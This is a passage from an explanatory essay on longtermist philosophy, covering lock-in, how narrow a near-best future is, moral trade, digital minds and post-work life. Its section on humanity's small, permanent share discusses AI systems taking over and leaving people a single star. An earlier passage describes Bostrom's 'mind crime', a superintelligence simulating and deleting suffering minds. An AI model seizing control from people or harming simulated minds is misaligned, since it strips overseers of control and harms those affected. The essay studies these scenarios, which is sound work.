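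MacAskill is not confident that lock-in will happen. He estimates that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. He also argues that extinction is less distinctive than it seems. If people died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he sees about an even chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. These guesses imply only about a one-in-four chance that extinction would leave the region empty, so much of the case for preventing it depends on human civilisation being better than its replacements.

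### Why a near-best future may be a narrow target

How much harm lock-in could do depends on how much prosperous futures differ in value. *Better Futures*, a collection of essays (MacAskill, 2025), argues that they differ enormously. The essays separate the chance that humanity survives from the value of the future if it does, measured as a share of the best that people could feasibly achieve. Suppose the chance of survival is 80 per cent and the average surviving future achieves 10 per cent of the best, so that the expected value is 8 per cent of the best. Making survival certain would raise it to 10 per cent, while tripling the quality of surviving futures would raise it to 24 per cent.

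In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one. They define value by gambles, so a future falls below half if a 50-50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than getting that future for certain. Many people would refuse this gamble if the certain future were pleasant enough, and anyone who would refuse it for every pleasant future has to reject the claim that pleasant futures usually fall below half.

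Their test case is a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy and free, war has ended and nature has recovered. It could still miss most of the possible value:

- Scale: if more happy lives make the world better, a flourishing galaxy could be worth billions of times as much as one solar system.
- Wellbeing: if only conscious experience matters, rich human lives might waste resources that could support far more bliss. If knowledge and friendship also matter, a universe of blissful minds without them might be nearly worthless.
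- Space: if the first settlers can keep whatever they reach, a few people might own nearly everything for ever. An equal division might instead give vast resources to people who waste them.

A simple model by Moorhouse and MacAskill shows how one error could remove most of a future's value. In the model, a future's value is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on a fifth has an average score of 0.74 but a value of only 0.066. With five factors, the average value is about 0.03, while a future at the 99.9th percentile reaches about 0.48. Only about 1.5 per cent of futures reach half that value.

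This result depends heavily on multiplying the five factors together. If they were averaged instead, about 69 per cent of futures would reach half the value of a future at the 99.9th percentile. Multiplication is plausible for some goods, since freedom is worth little to someone in constant agony, but a world with less artistic variety does not obviously lose the value of its happiness. The model also has no values below zero, so it leaves out futures worse than extinction.

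Moorhouse and MacAskill then ask which moral views would make a mostly great future easy to reach. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, a perfect society across the whole Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the possible value, because civilisation could affect about 20 billion galaxies. A limit on total value helps little if it applies to the whole universe, which may contain countless alien civilisations, because humanity's contribution would be so small that value would still rise almost in proportion to resources. If the limit applies only to humanity's contribution, and good and bad things count separately, a tiny amount of suffering could prevent the future from being mostly great. A mostly great future is easiest to reach if the limit applies to humanity's contribution and good things offset bad ones before it is applied, but Moorhouse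 and MacAskill consider that view rather implausible.

A future can score low without being miserable. One comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against imagining a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value as barren, when its inhabitants might be happier than anyone alive today.

### Whether reflection or trade could reach the target

Even a narrow target is easy to hit if people aim well. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers whether people might similarly work out what is good and pursue it. With superintelligent help, every person could run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years. Much disagreement might then disappear, because some of it comes from mistakes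 about facts or logic.

People agree today partly because health and money are useful for almost any goal. Someone who values pleasure and someone who values achievement both want a cure for cancer, but they may disagree completely about what to do with a galaxy. Longer reflection could also drive people apart, because small differences in their views could grow as they reason further. And some people would ignore the conclusions they reached. For example, a man might buy his wife a birthday present even if he suspected that endless ethical reflection would tell him to give the money to strangers.

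Past moral progress offers limited reassurance because oppressed groups often won their rights by protesting. Chickens cannot protest, and people could design digital minds never to complain. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. The arguments for convergence and compromise raised his estimate to nearly 10 per cent, and it is now 5 to 10 per cent. These estimates are personal judgements, and nobody knows how to measure the quantity.

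People could also cooperate without agreeing. Ord's *Moral Trade* describes exchanges that each side believes make the world better or help people meet their moral obligations more fully. Suppose two groups each control half of the 20 billion galaxies. One wants as many happy people as possible, and the other wants the Milky Way to remain a wilderness. If the first group leaves the Milky Way alone in return for all the other galaxies, both get almost everything they want. Trade achieves much less if both groups want every galaxy for different purposes, and each might get only half unless some way of living satisfied both.

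Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that rivals with different values may both expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything. But bargaining also makes threats possible. A rival might threaten to create suffering minds unless a group that hates suffering gave up its resources. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that people might carry out some of these threats, which could leave the future worse than nothing. A dictator or a hostile majority could also forbid the trades. Better institutions would reduce both problems, but only if they existed before the most important resources had permanent owners.

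### Mind crime and digital suffering

Nick Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for serious wrongs that a superintelligence might commit against minds inside its own computations. In *Superintelligence*, he imagines a system that simulates people in great detail to learn how they behave. If the simulations were conscious, the system might create them, make them suffer and delete them once it had the information it needed, with no sign of the harm outside the computer.

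People could cause harm on this scale without deliberate cruelty. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a future in which people own digital beings and treat them like other software. The beings might suffer, or merely have much worse lives than they could have had. If death is bad in itself, switching them off after each task could be a serious wrong even if they had enjoyed the work.

Greater capability matters because it multiplies the number of minds. Suppose running one human-like mind takes 10¹⁵ operations per second. A data centre that performs 10²¹ operations per second could then run a million minds, and a billion such data centres could run 10¹⁵. If only one mind in a million suffered badly, there would be a billion victims. Energy may not prevent this, since *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that the solar system could supply about a billion times as much energy as the sunlight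 that reaches Earth.

Nobody knows whether a computer can be conscious. Theories that identify consciousness with particular kinds of information processing imply that a computer running the right program could be conscious. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to the physical cause-and-effect structure of the hardware, so even a perfect simulation of a brain on an ordinary computer might feel nothing. On other theories, consciousness requires a living body. An AI system's reports about its feelings are weak evidence, because developers train it on human descriptions of feelings and can also train it to say that it has them or that it doesn't.

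This uncertainty makes both neglect and generosity risky. People could build an economy on suffering if they wrongly assume that digital minds feel nothing. They could also hand control of the government to machines that feel nothing, for no one's benefit, by giving them equal votes. A digital population of one million that doubled every year would outnumber eight billion people after 13 years. MacAskill told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like.

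### Life when nobody needs human effort

Even if everyone treated digital minds well, people might have nothing left to do. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom calls a world "post-instrumental" when human effort serves no practical purpose, even outside paid work. A person who runs to stay healthy could take a drug instead, and a student of Greek could have the language added directly to her brain. Hammerton (2024), in *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, says that AI would then pose an "existentialist" threat rather than an existential one, because machines could improve a person better than she could improve herself.

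Technology could change people as well as their work. Bostrom describes an invisible "exoskin" of sensors that would pull a hand away from a hot plate without pain. Similar methods might remove boredom, or even the wish for a purpose. It is unclear whether removing that wish would solve the problem of lacking a purpose or only stop people from minding it. The choice might also be permanent, because people who edit out their doubts could lose any reason to restore them. MacAskill gives the example of a religious believer who makes his faith immune to all future evidence.

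According to *Book review*, on the blog Bayesian Investor, much of Bostrom's answer is that social life could still give people purpose. For instance, someone who promises to cook dinner for a friend cannot keep the promise by sending a robot. The reviewer thinks Bostrom worries too much about the values of academics in rich Western countries, since some Eastern traditions discourage attachment to purpose. Retired people and children live without jobs, and few people consider that a tragedy. These are good reasons to doubt that losing work would make most people miserable, although retirement does not show what life would be like if every skill were obsolete.

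The reviewer also complains that Bostrom raises the problem of population growth without saying how hard it would be to solve. A population that grew by 1 per cent a year would be about 21,000 times as large after a thousand years. Settlers cannot travel faster than light, so the space they can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and a population growing at a constant percentage rate would eventually outgrow it. Even a technologically mature society would have to restrain growth, and a rule strong enough to do so everywhere might itself be a form of lock-in.

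A loss of meaning is not by itself an existential catastrophe, because people who found their lives empty could still try other ways of living. It would become one only if they could never recover and had lost most of what made the future valuable. Contentment does not rule out such a catastrophe. A population designed to be delighted with a tiny part of what was possible could have permanently lost almost all the value its future might have held.

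### Humanity with a small, permanent share

AI systems that took over might also let everyone live. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* considers this a likely result of current AI development. It argues that advanced AI would have no practical use for people, and so no reason to exploit them as farmers exploit animals. Keeping humanity alive would take almost none of the AI systems' resources. AI systems trained on human writing might also care about people at least slightly, just as people would probably not want to exterminate a harmless civilisation of octopuses.

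If the minds in charge cared only slightly about people, people might get a good life but not much more. By the essay's estimate, settlers could reach about four billion galaxies, fewer than Moorhouse and MacAskill's 20 billion, but people might receive the resources of a single star. They could live very long, healthy lives and be free within their territory, but they could never grow into minds as powerful as the ones in charge, and in the very distant future their energy would run out sooner.

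One commenter calls this outcome fragile because AI systems that cared slightly less might let humanity die, while systems that cared slightly more might share power. Another points out that billionaires do not give every stranger a few dollars, even though they would hardly notice the cost. A third answers that people do spend something on preserving endangered species and historic objects, and that a similar share of the AI systems' resources would be enough to keep humanity alive. But the systems would still choose how to preserve humanity. They might scan everyone's brain, use the Earth for something else and recreate humanity later, which would kill the people now living if a copy does not count as survival.

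Whether this would be an existential catastrophe depends on what people count as humanity's potential. If value grows with resources, losing nearly all of them is a catastrophe even if every remaining person is happy. If a few billion good lives are nearly as valuable as a galaxy full of them, the loss may not be a catastrophe, although people who value self-government for its own sake would still object to permanently losing control. MacAskill notes that AI systems would probably go on to build a civilisation after a takeover, so calling the result bad for the long term also requires judging that their civilisation would be worse than a human one.

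### Proposals for the problems that remain after alignment

Researchers can begin now to study how to treat digital minds, divide up space and prevent lock-in. This work is inexpensive and could shape the first laws on these subjects. But philosophers have argued about some of these questions for centuries, so another decade of work may not settle them. Solving one problem may also help little if another, left unsolved, is enough to ruin the future. If five independent problems each have a 50 per cent chance of being solved, the chance of solving all five is about 3 per cent. Guaranteeing a solution to one of them raises that to about 6 per cent, while raising the chance for each from 50 to 70 per cent raises it to about 17 per cent. This favours work on institutions that can correct many kinds of mistake.

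AI systems could do much of the thinking needed to avoid lasting moral mistakes. A superintelligence aligned with what its owner would want after careful reflection would already take account of animals, digital minds and future people if the owner cared about them. The main remaining problem would then be a political struggle over whose values the system serves. This view is too optimistic if AI becomes good at philosophy later than at AI research. Such a delay is plausible because developers can test a program but have no agreed way to grade an answer about consciousness. Even if AI answered correctly, most people who learned that their digital workers were suffering might keep using them, as people who disapprove of factory farms often still buy the meat.

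A pause would provide time for research and public debate. The best time for one might be after AI systems can help with philosophy but before they can rapidly improve themselves, though nobody knows whether that interval will exist or how long it would last. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that even a thousand-year delay would be short compared with the future at stake. It adds that a world able to maintain such a pause could probably manage its other man-made risks. This is not certain, because large data centres may be easier to find than a small laboratory making a virus. A pause could also delay better medicine until after some people now alive have died, and it would achieve little if nobody used the time for research or debate.

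Ord proposes that once humanity has reached existential security, it should undertake a "long reflection", spending perhaps centuries considering what kind of future it wants before making irreversible choices. *How to Make the Future Better* suggests delaying large-scale space settlement to keep options open, partly because one country or company could otherwise turn a brief lead into permanent superiority without fighting anyone. Unlike a pause on AI, a long reflection would let people use advanced medicine and advice while they deliberated.

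A ban on settlement during a period of reflection would be difficult to enforce. Hanson describes MacAskill as wanting a central power strong enough to stop change for a while and limit competition between values. The ban would have to cover everyone, because a single group of settlers that left early might claim resources nobody could recover. The authority enforcing it could then refuse to end the reflection, or declare it finished once people agreed with the authority. Fixed terms of office and several independent enforcers would reduce that danger, but they would also make it easier for one enforcer to let settlers leave.
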